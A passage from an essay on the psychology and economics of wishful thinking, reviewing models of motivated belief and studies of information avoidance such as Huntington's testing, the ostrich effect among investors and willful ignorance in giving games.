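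On this theory, a little optimism is usually worth having, because it brings pleasure right away, while a slight change to the best possible decision does almost no harm. Suppose that someone who overestimates the chance of a pay rise by x percentage points gains x units of pleasure but loses x²/10 units through overspending. An error of 1 point brings a gain of 1 unit and a loss of 0.1. An error of 5 points brings a gain of 5 units and a loss of 2.5, which is the largest possible net gain. At 10 points, the loss equals the gain.

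So the harm from bad decisions limits self-deception here. Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that people can't believe an impossible event could happen. A woman may overestimate her lottery ticket's chances, but she can't expect to win without a ticket.

People with the same tastes and the same evidence can end up with opposite beliefs. In one example, a risky investment has a 0.75 chance of doing well, and people can either buy it or bet against it. At the price that balances the two sides, 78 per cent of people put the chance at 0.82 and buy, while the other 22 per cent put it at 0.38 and bet against it, so nobody believes the true figure. Both groups are optimistic about their own bets, although the second group would sound pessimistic if asked about the investment.

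It is less clear how anyone could strike this balance, since finding the best false belief requires knowing the true probabilities. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out hopeful and unconsciously think harder when a mistake would do them more harm. They note that weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds make very accurate predictions. A defender of the prediction account could explain this accuracy in much the same way, because people whose mistakes have serious consequences have good reason to study the evidence, whatever they would like to be true.

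### How people might fool themselves

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat beliefs as things that people consume and invest in. Some beliefs, such as the hope of getting well, have emotional value. Others, such as confidence, are useful because they help people stick with long projects and persuade others. But the useful belief isn't always the optimistic one. A student who would stop revising if she thought she was gifted may do better to believe that she got a good mark in her last exam because it was easy.

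In one model, a person first receives good or bad news. Her beliefs then affect how she feels and how hard she works, until the truth comes out and she suffers the consequences of any mistakes. After bad news, she can accept it and live with a grim prospect, or deny it and feel better for a while. She may refuse to hear the news, fail to take it in, or create evidence against it. For instance, a man worried about his heart might run up several flights of stairs to prove that it is healthy.

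Selective memory would make denial easier. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which people answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later the experimenters showed them those questions and two new ones, with the answers, and rewarded them for recalling how they had done. Remembering a wrong answer as correct was six times as likely as the opposite mistake. For the new questions, 56 per cent "remembered" answering correctly and 9 per cent incorrectly. These memories are flattering, but the participants had the answers in front of them, and an answer often seems obvious once seen, so some could have made these errors without any wish to look clever.

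The harm from mistakes limits self-deception in this account too. People must also hide the self-deception from themselves, so the news or their own motives must be somewhat ambiguous, although Bénabou and Tirole think a flimsy excuse is often enough.

Self-knowledge also limits self-deception. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 100 employees receive a poor appraisal and the other 50 a good one, and that half of those with a poor appraisal later forget it. Now 75 people remember no poor appraisal, and 50 of them had a good one. If they all know how their memories work, each should have a credence of 50/75, or about 0.67, that the appraisal was good. The 25 who forgot are too hopeful, and the 50 who did well are less confident than they should be. If everyone with a poor appraisal forgot it, remembering no poor appraisal would be no evidence of a good one, and all 100 people would have a credence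 of 0.5. Self-deception can therefore survive self-knowledge, but it makes people enjoy good news less.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, other people's denial can weaken or strengthen a person's temptation to deny bad news. If colleagues press on and this helps the project, the news is easier to bear and the person has less reason to deny it. Denial spreads most where it does the most harm, because making a looming failure worse also makes the facts more frightening.

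### Trading comfort against the evidence

Helen has been tired for months. Her symptoms and a blood test, taken together, support a credence of 0.8 that she has a certain illness, and she would much rather think she was healthy. Caplin and Leahy model cases like hers by giving a score to each belief she might settle on:

score = expected comfort − (1/θ) × divergence

Expected comfort is the comfort of each possibility, weighted by her credence in it. The divergence measures how far her credences, q, have moved from the ones the evidence supports, p:

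divergence = q(ill) × ln[q(ill) / p(ill)] + q(healthy) × ln[q(healthy) / p(healthy)]

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if Helen believes exactly what the evidence supports, and it grows slowly at first and then faster as she moves away. The number θ represents how easily she can bend her beliefs. Let θ be 1, and let the thought of being healthy be worth 1 unit of comfort and the thought of being ill 0. Some of her options are then:

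| Credence in illness | Expected comfort | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 |

The exact answer comes from multiplying each credence by exp(comfort) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For "healthy" this gives 0.2 × 2.718, or 0.544, and "ill" stays at 0.8 because exp(0) is 1. Helen's credence in illness is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.544), or about 0.60.

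This way of modelling motivated beliefs is common in economics, according to *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023). Caplin and Leahy justify the divergence by arguing that people find it harder to hold a belief the more plainly experience contradicts it. They don't specify whether Helen distorts her belief through memory, attention or something else.

With these numbers, wishes have the most influence when the evidence is mixed. If the evidence gave Helen a 0.38 chance of being healthy, she would put the chance at 0.62, and so would think she was probably healthy when the evidence suggested she probably wasn't. A chance of 0.01 would rise only to about 0.03, and a chance of zero would stay at zero however comforting the belief was.

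The model can also explain why people put things off. In an example from Caplin and Leahy, doing a task today costs 1. Doing it tomorrow costs 0.5 if the person is free. If they are busy, they must do it the day after, at a cost of 2. They are equally likely to be free or busy, so waiting costs 1.25 on average and the person should act now. A wishful thinker believes there is an 82 per cent chance of being free, which makes waiting seem to cost 0.77. Adding the cost of distorting the belief brings this to 0.99, slightly less than the cost of acting today, so the person delays.

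Caplin and Leahy's model limits self-deception differently from Brunnermeier and Parker's. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020), which also assumes a psychological penalty for distorting beliefs, draws the same contrast with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. Suppose that Helen's illness has no treatment and none of her decisions depend on whether she has it. Brunnermeier and Parker's basic theory would let her feel certain that she was healthy, because the mistake would do her no harm, whereas Caplin and Leahy's model would leave her at 0.60. If a treatment existed that worked only when started early, Brunnermeier and Parker would expect her to become more realistic, because a mistake could now kill her. In Caplin and Leahy's model, the treatment would have this effect only if it made the illness less frightening to think about.

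### The same credence without the comfort

Joan has the same symptoms as Helen and the same test result, but comfort has no effect on what she believes. Suppose that this evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the patient is ill and 0.2 if she is healthy. Helen's prior credence in illness was 0.5, which is why the evidence supports 0.8 in her case. Joan comes from a family in which hardly anyone gets ill, and her prior was 0.27. Bayes' rule gives her a posterior of

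(0.27 × 0.8) / (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2) = 0.216 / 0.362

or about 0.60. She and Helen now have the same credence, and a doctor who asked each of them how likely she was to be ill could not tell which one was thinking wishfully.

For any amount of comfort in this model, some prior would produce the same credences without it. Bayes' rule multiplies credences and rescales them, and comfort does the same, so the extra factor of 2.718 gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the evidence.

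More evidence doesn't help tell Helen and Joan apart, either. If a second test is as informative as all the evidence so far and also comes back positive, the combined evidence would take someone who started at 0.5 to 0.94. Helen and Joan would both be at about 0.855. This assumes that comfort acts once, on the evidence as a whole. If it acts again with each new result, Helen will reach only 0.68 and Joan will no longer match her. But Helen would then match a third patient who started at 0.5 and thought each set of results was only about one and a half times as likely in someone who was ill as in someone who wasn't.

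Economists who build these models recognise the problem. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that the people in their theory could equally well be ordinary Bayesians who happen to have the most agreeable priors. In a second version of Caplin and Leahy's model, people choose how to interpret each signal and then apply Bayes' rule correctly. Helen might decide, for example, that the laboratory produces many false positives. She would consider her reasoning impartial, but an observer who knew the laboratory's record would not.

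Observing people's choices doesn't settle the question either. In Caplin and Leahy's first model, a wishful thinker makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different tastes. Caplin and Leahy suggest collecting data on beliefs as well as choices, which would show that Helen's credence was too low but not why.

The two explanations predict different credences if something changes how Helen feels about being ill. If she learns that the illness now has a painless and certain cure, so that it is no worse to think about than good health, her credence should rise to 0.8, while Joan's should stay at 0.60. Experimenters can do something similar by varying what is at stake, as Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did with electric shocks and monetary losses in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*.

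The order in which people learn things may also help. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that order should not affect a Bayesian's final beliefs, but that it may matter if one piece of information changes how a person wants to treat another. If Helen heard about the cure before her test result, she would have no reason to explain the result away, but if she heard about it afterwards, she might already have done so. Joan should end up with the same belief either way, although ordinary forgetting could make the order matter for her too.

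### A price for changing one's mind

Hyland and Albarracin measure the distance a belief has to travel from the prior, where Caplin and Leahy measure its distance from what the evidence supports. In symbols, their score for adopting credences q after an observation o is

F = U(q) + α × E[ln p(o | s)] − λ × D(q ‖ p)

As before, the terms stand for how good the belief feels, how well it explains the observation and what it costs to change one's mind. E averages over the possible states of the world s, using the new credences as weights, and D is the divergence from the prior p. If the comfort of a belief is proportional to the credence in it, as in the simulations, the best new credence is proportional to

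prior × likelihood^(α/λ) × exp(comfort/λ)

With α and λ both at 1, this is the same calculation that gave Helen a belief of 0.60. If λ is 10, she moves only from her prior of 0.5 to 0.51. Her belief is then badly wrong, but comfort contributes little to the error, and she would be just as stubborn about a frightening belief if she had started with one.

The number α is harder to interpret. Hyland and Albarracin describe a high value as a stronger desire to explain the data, but a high value can also make a person less accurate. If α is 3 and λ is 1, Helen counts the same evidence three times and reaches 0.96, well above the 0.8 it supports.

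The burden of changing one's mind is meant to include the energy the brain uses to revise beliefs and the possible loss of friends or status. Hyland and Albarracin say it is unclear how much the energy matters. They also cite research in which American partisans expected a much stronger backlash for voicing dissent than they got (d = 0.87), so people may be trying to avoid a social penalty that is smaller than they think. But that research concerned what people say in public, and someone can give up a belief without saying so. The social penalty also depends on which belief a person gives up, while mental effort presumably depends more on how much has to change. Only avoiding the social penalty looks like the kind of need that the need account describes.

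In the first set of simulations, an agent with a prior of 0.3 received one piece of evidence, which ranged from very unwelcome to very welcome. Raising λ kept the agent closer to its prior, and raising α made it respond more to the evidence and less to comfort.

The second set gave an agent a choice of evidence. When the welcome evidence would require a big change of mind and the unwelcome evidence a small one, the agent chose the welcome evidence as long as the penalty for changing its mind was small, and switched to the unwelcome evidence when λ passed a threshold. When the welcome evidence also fitted better with what the agent already thought, it chose that evidence every time. This reproduces people's habit of reading whatever agrees with them. A third set produced the polarisation between agents with opposite preferences.

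Hyland and Albarracin leave testing the model on people for later. They don't compare it with an alternative model that has no preferences, such as one in which the two agents start with different priors or trust different sources. The model also represents one update at a time, although most false beliefs that interest psychologists have survived years of evidence.

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, separates accuracy from value more sharply. In this model, Bayes' rule first gives an accurate posterior outside awareness. The mind then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis and consciously believes the winner, rather as Pascal recommended believing in God because of what was at stake. Suppose that believing she is ill is worth 4 to Helen if she is and 0 if she isn't, and that believing she is healthy is worth 10 if she is and 2 if she isn't. With a posterior of 0.8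 for illness, the values are

- believing "ill": 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2
- believing "healthy": 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

So Helen believes she is healthy, although some part of her has calculated that she probably isn't. Her confidence, 0.4, is the difference between the two values rather than a probability. If the comfort of feeling healthy gradually declined, she would suddenly switch to believing she was ill, whereas Caplin and Leahy would expect her credence in being ill to rise gradually. A study that tracked people's beliefs as the stakes changed might distinguish these models, provided it asked for both a verdict and a probability.

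### Whether all thinking is wishful

*Embodied Irrationality?* gives the common description of wishful thinking as believing what one would like to be true. Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston (2020) use the term much more broadly in *All Thinking is 'Wishful' Thinking*. They want to explain why people sometimes seek new information and at other times avoid it or refuse to change their minds. They argue that nobody forms beliefs without some motivation, whereas psychologists often describe this behavior as a contest between thinking and motivation. To support their argument, they combine active inference with research on epistemic motivation, which studies why people want knowledge or certainty.

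Helen might go to the doctor because she can't stand not knowing whether she is ill. Her wish for an answer then explains why she forms a belief, but "you are ill" would satisfy it just as well as "you are healthy". She might hate the answer and still believe it. Her belief would be wishful thinking in the broad sense, since a wish led her to form it, but not in the usual sense of believing something because she wants it to be true.

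Active inference supports the thesis less than it may seem to. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* compares active inference to self-fulfilling prophecy, because agents act to make their predictions come true. As with the hand reaching for a glass, the action makes the prediction true, so no false belief remains. Wishes can also affect perception. In an example from *Friston, Free Energy, and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy*, someone longing to see their brother mistakes a stranger for him. The wish does cause this mistake, but a closer look at the stranger's face would normally correct it.

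So even if all thinking is wishful, it doesn't follow that every false belief serves a need. The man in Leeds may once have wanted to know the capital of Australia, perhaps for a school test. That would make his thinking wishful in the broad sense, but he didn't want the answer to be Sydney. The desire for accuracy also counts as a motive under this thesis, so the thesis would be true even of people who followed the evidence perfectly.

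### Feelings as evidence

Two people who start with the same prior, see the same evidence and follow Bayes' rule should reach the same conclusion. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that people with opposite goals can reach opposite conclusions without breaking the rule, because setting a goal gives them extra evidence in the form of feelings. The important feelings are "affective prediction errors", the differences between how people expected to feel and how they actually feel.

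Two hypothetical law students read the same evenly balanced case file, and each starts with a credence of 0.5 that the defendant is innocent. Clare's goal is to get him acquitted, and she feels unexpectedly warm towards him as she reads. Tom's goal is to get him convicted, and he feels an unexpected dislike. Each treats the feeling as evidence of whether the defendant is guilty. If Clare thinks she would be twice as likely to feel this warmth towards an innocent man as towards a guilty one, her credence in his innocence should rise to 0.67. If Tom thinks he would be twice as likely to feel this dislike towards a guilty man as towards an innocent one, his credence should fall to 0.33. Both would then have followed Bayes' rule, and each would have moved towards the conclusion that suits their goal.

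Melnikoff and Strohminger report five experiments in which such feelings shifted people's beliefs toward what they wanted. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to reproduce the results from the original data. They fully reproduced the reported results of the first two experiments after rewriting some of the analysis code, and the findings of the first three held up when they put back participants who had failed attention checks. They found no data or code for the fourth experiment and reproduced the fifth only in part. These checks make errors in the analyses of the early experiments less likely, but they involved no new participants.

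The theory can be tested because researchers can ask people about their feelings and try to alter those feelings separately. If psychologists only inferred the feelings from the change in belief, they would explain nothing, since almost any change of mind fits Bayes' rule if we can invent a private piece of evidence to account for it. Researchers could instead tell Clare that a pill had caused her warmth towards the defendant, as in the placebo experiment on dissonance. If she then went back to 0.5, that would strongly suggest she had been using the feeling as evidence.

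It would not follow that her original conclusion was reasonable. Her goal probably would have made her warm to the defendant whether or not he was innocent. If so, the feeling is not evidence either way, and she should have stayed at 0.5. She calculated correctly but was mistaken about where her feelings came from. So the theory explains how wishful thinking could happen and makes it look less like a failure to calculate, but people who think this way still draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

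It also gives the need account only limited support. Clare's reasoning is motivated, because her goal affects what she believes. But she treats her feeling as evidence, and the belief it leads to doesn't have to bring her any relief. Suppose the trial is called off and she stops caring about the outcome. Her belief should then fade if comfort was keeping it in place. But if she had simply taken her warmth towards the defendant as evidence, she might go on thinking he was innocent for years, long after she had forgotten why.

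## Choosing not to know

Helen and Clare had both seen their evidence, and the question was how they weighed it. A simpler way to keep a comfortable belief is to never look at the evidence. But people fail to look for many reasons, most of them unrelated to comfort.

Some people are ignorant of a fact because they have never encountered it. A man might not know that Canberra is Australia's capital until a friend corrects him. Others know there is an answer and decide it isn't worth the trouble. A shopper could save 40p on rice by comparing three supermarkets, but she would rather spend her Saturday morning on something else. And some people avoid an answer that matters to them and takes almost no effort to get, like a student who leaves the email with her exam result unread for a week.

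Only the student's ignorance directly supports the need account, because only she would refuse to listen if someone tried to tell her. The man in Leeds wasn't avoiding anything, and the shopper would be happy to hear the prices if someone read them out. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) call a conscious choice not to seek or use information "deliberate ignorance". They argue that it is not an anomaly and has several functions, so even the student may have a motive other than relief.

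### What free information is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for someone who cares only about outcomes. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose the man with the unopened bank statements has to decide whether to go on his holiday. It is worth 10 units to him if he has the money, and it will cost him 20 if he is overdrawn. Cancelling is worth 0. His credence that he is solvent is 0.9, so if he decides without looking, going is worth

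0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

and he should go. If he opens the latest statement first, he can go if he is solvent and cancel if he isn't, which is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Looking is therefore worth 2 units. In general, if e stands for each answer he might get,

Σ p(e) × (best expected utility given e) ≥ best of Σ p(e) × (expected utility given e)

On the left, he picks the best act after each answer, while on the right he has to pick one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because he could always ignore the answer. The two sides are equal only when no answer would let him do better by changing his act.

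The proof assumes that looking uses up nothing he values, that he will update by Bayes' rule, and that looking doesn't itself change how things turn out. Schwarz thinks the conclusion is plainly false as a general claim, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes through what the proof presupposes. The theorem is still useful here because it narrows down why someone might refuse relevant information. Either one of these assumptions fails, or the person cares about something besides outcomes.

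Dread doesn't explain the man's refusal if his distress is proportional to his credence that he is overdrawn. Suppose his distress is always 30 times that credence. If he doesn't look, his distress is 0.1 × 30, or 3. If he looks, he has a 10 per cent chance of feeling 30 and a 90 per cent chance of feeling nothing, which also averages 3. Dread then makes no difference to the choice, and he should still open the envelope.

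Fear will keep the man from opening the envelope only if doubt hurts less than in proportion to the chance of bad news. If he can put the matter out of his mind, so that doubt lowers his utility by only half a unit, leaving the envelope shut is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and opening it is worth 9 − 3 = 6, so he leaves it shut. Belief-based utility alone therefore isn't enough to explain avoidance. Either certainty must also bring some extra pain, or ignorance must allow people to be more hopeful than their evidence justifies.

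### Other reasons to refuse

Several motives for refusing free information have little to do with relief.

Ignorance can be strategic. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't give it to a robber, though this protects her only if the robber believes it. Ignorance can also make grading fairer, as when an examiner asks for scripts without names because he doesn't trust himself to ignore the names.

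Some people avoid information because they want suspense. A fan who has recorded a match will avoid hearing the score all afternoon so that he feels more tension when he watches it.

Ignorance can also preserve an excuse. A diner who never asks how the chicken lived can say that she didn't know. Her ignorance is another kind of strategy if the excuse is for other people, but it comes close to what the need account describes if the excuse lets her go on thinking well of herself.

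### The test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually destroys control of movement and thought, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50. It has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone will develop it.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease. None had taken the genetic test for the disease when they joined, and about 7 per cent took it over ten years.

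When the researchers asked people why they hadn't taken the test, 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Only 20 per cent gave the expense as an important reason, and 8 per cent the time. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and counselling may double the bill. Testing before symptoms appeared was only slightly more common in Canada (about 7 per cent) than in the United States (about 5 per cent), although people in Canada have less reason to worry about losing insurance.

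Participants also underestimated their risk. Clinicians examined them regularly for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. People with few signs estimated their risk of carrying the gene at about 40 per cent on average, when it was about 50. People whose signs made the clinicians at least 99 per cent sure they had the disease estimated it at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

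They acted on these beliefs too. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't. Those who were uncertain retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't have it.

Oster and colleagues explain all this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest overall. They add that a test puts an end to this freedom. Except at the highest risks, their model gives

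value of testing = p × (Ω − δ) − C

Here p is the risk of having the gene, Ω is the harm of living as if healthy when one is ill, δ is how much a person cares about looking forward to the future, and C is the cost of the test. Suppose a woman has a risk of 0.5 and an Ω of 0.6. If she doesn't care about looking forward to the future (δ = 0), the test is worth 0.3 to her before its cost. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only 0.05, and a small fee could deter her. If δ is as large as Ω, she will refuse even a free test. For people who might take the test, its value rises with p, and participants were indeed more likely to take it as their signs got worse.

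The prediction account can explain some of this. Nobody told the participants what the clinicians had seen, and the disease can impair people's awareness of their own symptoms, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Someone who felt well and started with an estimate of 50 per cent might keep it for lack of evidence. But Oster and colleagues adjusted the true risks for the chance that people hadn't noticed their symptoms, and found the same failure to update among people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused. Missing evidence is an even weaker explanation for the participants with marked signs who said they had no chance at all, because they knew they had an affected parent.

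People who already accepted that they had symptoms were much more willing to take the test. In this study 30 per cent of them had taken it, and in another, 75 per cent of people who noticed symptoms went on to take it. The test costs them as much as anyone else and they learn less from it, but they no longer have any hope to lose. This fits the need account well, although some of them may have wanted proof for a disability claim.

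Oster and colleagues also cite a study in Malawi in which 20 per cent of people did not collect their HIV test results even though they would have been paid to. The payment makes expense a less likely explanation, but it may not have outweighed the worry that a neighbour would see them at the clinic.

### Who avoids medical news

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 per cent of people avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The figure was 24 per cent for diabetes, 29 for cancer, 32 for HIV, 40 for Huntington's and 41 for Alzheimer's, though the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies.

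The figure for Huntington's is far below the 93 per cent of Oster's participants who never took the test. One reason may be that some studies ask what people would do, and more people say they would take a test than actually take it.

Avoidance was most common for the diseases medicine can do least about. This could be because the news is more frightening or because it is less useful. Good's theorem implies that people have no reason to go to any trouble for news they can't use.

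The correlations are evidence against fear of the diagnosis being the main cause of avoidance. Perceived threat from the disease had no overall relationship with avoidance (r = 0.00), and anxiety had a weak one (r = 0.14). Avoidance was more closely related to expecting stigma (r = 0.36, from three studies), feeling overloaded with information (0.26), having little confidence in one's ability to cope (self-efficacy, −0.28) and distrusting the medical system (trust, −0.25).

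The zero correlation with threat may result from two opposite effects, since a threat can lead one person to see a doctor and another to stay away. In individual studies the correlation ranged from −0.42 to 0.28. But people can also avoid information without protecting a pleasant belief. Someone who feels overloaded may avoid a leaflet whatever it contains, and someone who distrusts doctors may see no point in asking them.

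### Investors in a falling market

Checking an investment account online is free and takes seconds. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, reasoned that investors hear from the news whether the market is up or down, so they can guess what they will see before they log in. If bad news hurts more when people look at it directly, investors should log in less after the market falls.

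Between 2002 and 2004, a market rise of one percentage point above its average for the previous four days was associated with 120 to 140 more look-ups of Swedish pension accounts that day, compared with a daily average of nearly 9,800. At the American firm Vanguard between 2006 and 2008, the same rise was associated with 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, compared with a daily average of about 417,000. The Swedish result was statistically weak in one of the two main analyses.

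In a larger study, *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues tracked the individual accounts of 100,000 Vanguard retirement savers through 2007 and 2008. These savers received no paper statements, and their logins fell by 9.5 per cent the day after the market dropped. Few were looking for a chance to trade, since the median saver logged in on 36 days over the two years and traded on one.

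Savers who held only bonds did the opposite and logged in more when shares fell. Both groups saw the same news, so this is good evidence against the idea that people log in more in a rising market because extra coverage prompts them to look.

However, savers logged in more after a one-day market fall of more than about 3 per cent than after a flat day. Many also checked their accounts during the crash of late 2008, when they must have known they had lost money. They may have wanted to consider selling, or just to know how much they had lost.

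*When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. In its model, learning uses resources and the world keeps changing, so a sensible person chooses when to check. If good and bad conditions differ in certain ways, that person will check less often after bad news. The paper adds that real investors may still be biased.

This explanation does not easily account for people who look again at information they already have. Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, found that investors gave disproportionate attention to good news about their stocks that they had already seen. They had nothing left to learn from it, so they probably looked because they enjoyed it. Research on bank accounts, reported in the World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018), similarly found that people's feelings about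 the information explained when they looked, while costs and practical benefits did not.

Enjoying good news is different from hiding from bad news, though, and neither has to produce a false belief. A saver who avoids checking her balance the day after a market fall usually knows that she has lost money, but not how much. The Huntington's study is better evidence for the need account because it measured what people believed as well as whether they got tested.

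### Not looking at what happens to others

Much of the research on refusing free information uses a game about money. As *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* describes it, one player chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. In another version, she sees only her own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs may be the same as before, or they may be swapped, so that the stranger gets $5 if she takes $6 and $1 if she takes $5. If they are swapped, taking $6 is better for both of them. She can click a button to find out for free.

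*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty per cent of participants chose not to learn how their decision would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information. Vu and colleagues consider this consistent with people wanting an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

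tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, think it is too early to conclude that selfishness is the main cause. A player who hasn't looked has no reason to turn down the extra dollar, so she will take it whether she was avoiding guilt or wasn't paying attention. They had 878 people make three kinds of choice, each once with everything visible and once with some payoffs hidden until they clicked. The last column shows how far the hidden payoffs moved people towards the selfish, efficient or less generous option.

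| Choice | Plausible reasons for not looking | Didn't look | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| More for oneself or more for a charity | Excuse, dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| A fair or an efficient split between two charities | Dislike of trade-offs, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| More or less for one charity, with nothing to lose | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

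People were almost as likely not to look when they were dividing money between two charities. Their own money was not at stake, so they had no use for an excuse to be selfish.

In the choice between oneself and a charity, 41 per cent of the refusals to look at the consequences came from people who looked in the other two situations. But many of these people took the selfish option even when they could see the consequences, so the information would have made no difference to what they did. Only 21 per cent of the refusals came from people who fully fitted the excuse explanation: they looked in the other two situations, gave when they could see the consequences, and kept the money when they didn't have to see them. A third came from people who didn't look in any of the three situations.

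The share due to inattention may be even higher, because participants became more likely to look as the study went on, and only the last session included the choice in which payoffs were hidden and they had nothing to lose.

It is also unclear what false belief these players are protecting. They know there is an even chance that their choice hurts someone. At most, not looking helps them believe that they are generous people.

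### Curiosity about bad news

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments in which people exposed themselves to unpleasant things, such as shocks from a pen, out of curiosity. This suggests that people don't generally avoid information that would make them feel bad.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes a first experiment in which 54 students waited in a room with ten pens that they could click to pass the time. Half the students could tell from coloured stickers which five pens would give a shock. They clicked about three pens on average, including two that gave shocks. The others knew only that some pens would give a shock, and they clicked about five. They also got more shocks, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*.

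In another experiment, each of 48 buttons on a screen played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Students who mostly couldn't tell which sound was coming pressed about 39 buttons, against 28 for students who mostly could. The students who pressed more also felt worse afterwards. In an online study, people uncovered fewer pictures of insects if they first had to predict how they would feel about uncovering them.

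These experiments show that people don't always avoid distress. A defender of the need account could answer that uncertainty is a kind of tension, much as Peirce thought, and that clicking the pen relieves it. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* quotes the psychologist Abraham Maslow's general point that people both seek knowledge and avoid it to reduce anxiety. That may well be true, but the defender has to say beforehand which to expect, as with the man who might either put his overdraft out of his mind or lie awake over it.

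Whether people seek or avoid bad news may depend on the stakes. A shock is over in a second, whereas someone who tests positive for Huntington's lives with the result for life. Curiosity and avoidance can also operate together. *Information‐seeking when information doesn't matter* found that people searched more for gains than for losses, and more for unknown outcomes than for known ones, even though the information was useless in every case.

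*Subjective functions* (2025) tries to explain both cases with the single rule that an agent prefers actions it expects to turn out better than its current estimates. An agent whose estimates are too hopeful avoids information because it will tend to disappoint, while one whose estimates are too gloomy seeks it out. This fits the optimists who refused the Huntington's test. It fits the chalkboard case less well, unless the students had expected the noise to be worse than it was.

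### Whether looking away brings any relief

The writer Sarah Constantin doubts that avoiding a fact spares anyone much. Someone who wants to believe that she can still catch her train has to avoid checking her watch. But she wouldn't avoid it if she didn't already suspect what it would show. Constantin's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To avoid something because it would upset her, a person must have some idea of what she is avoiding.
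2. That idea is already upsetting her.
3. Looking away leaves it in place, along with its conflict with what she wants to believe.
4. She doesn't notice, because she mistakes her present state for not being upset.

Constantin doesn't conclude that people should grit their teeth and look. She recommends that they first work out what is bothering them now.

The argument fits the man with the drawer well if he suspects that he is overdrawn. He has had a low-level worry since June, and every envelope revives it. But the argument doesn't refute the need account. Relief can reinforce his habit as long as he feels better with the envelope in the drawer than he did with it in his hand. He might feel even better a week after opening it, but he won't find out if he never opens it. Constantin could be right that avoidance prolongs his distress, and the need account could still be right about why he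 keeps avoiding the envelopes.

Her first two steps are less convincing when people avoid an answer without suspecting what it is. The fan with the recorded match may think his team has won, and he doesn't want to hear that either. A patient who feels overloaded may throw away a leaflet without any idea what it says. In Karlsson and colleagues' model, some investors avoid their accounts after a flat day, when a gain is as likely as a loss, because looking intensifies both the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss, and the pain would be greater. In the Swedish and Vanguard data, investors looked less often in flat markets than in rising ones.

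A woman of 25 might have a parent with Huntington's but no symptoms herself. She correctly puts her risk at 50 per cent and declines the test. She has a threat in mind, but her beliefs don't conflict with one another or with the evidence, and the test has an even chance of replacing her worry with something much worse. Declining it may be a reasonable way to live with the risk.

Avoidance doesn't always grow with suspicion, either. The participants in the Huntington's study became more likely to take the test as their signs got worse. In *How women respond to uncertainty in the context of genetic screening*, most of the women interviewed wanted to learn more, often because they felt uncertain, though uncertainty could also lead to avoidance. By contrast, *Information‐seeking when information doesn't matter* found that as people became more certain whether they had a gain or a loss, their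 preference for looking up gains over losses grew, which is closer to what Constantin would expect.

A narrower version of her argument holds up better: people who avoid a fact out of fear must already have an unpleasant possibility in mind, and avoiding the fact won't get rid of that possibility. Researchers could measure whether these people would be calmer if they learned the fact. Offer and colleagues planned to combine the evidence on outcomes for avoiders, including well-being and lifespan, but found too little of it.

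Hennicke (2026), in a conference talk on wishful thinking, argued that people who protect a belief by avoiding doubt come to dislike doubting themselves at all. They may then have trouble learning how the belief harms them, because finding out would mean doubting it.

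## False beliefs that hurt the person who holds them

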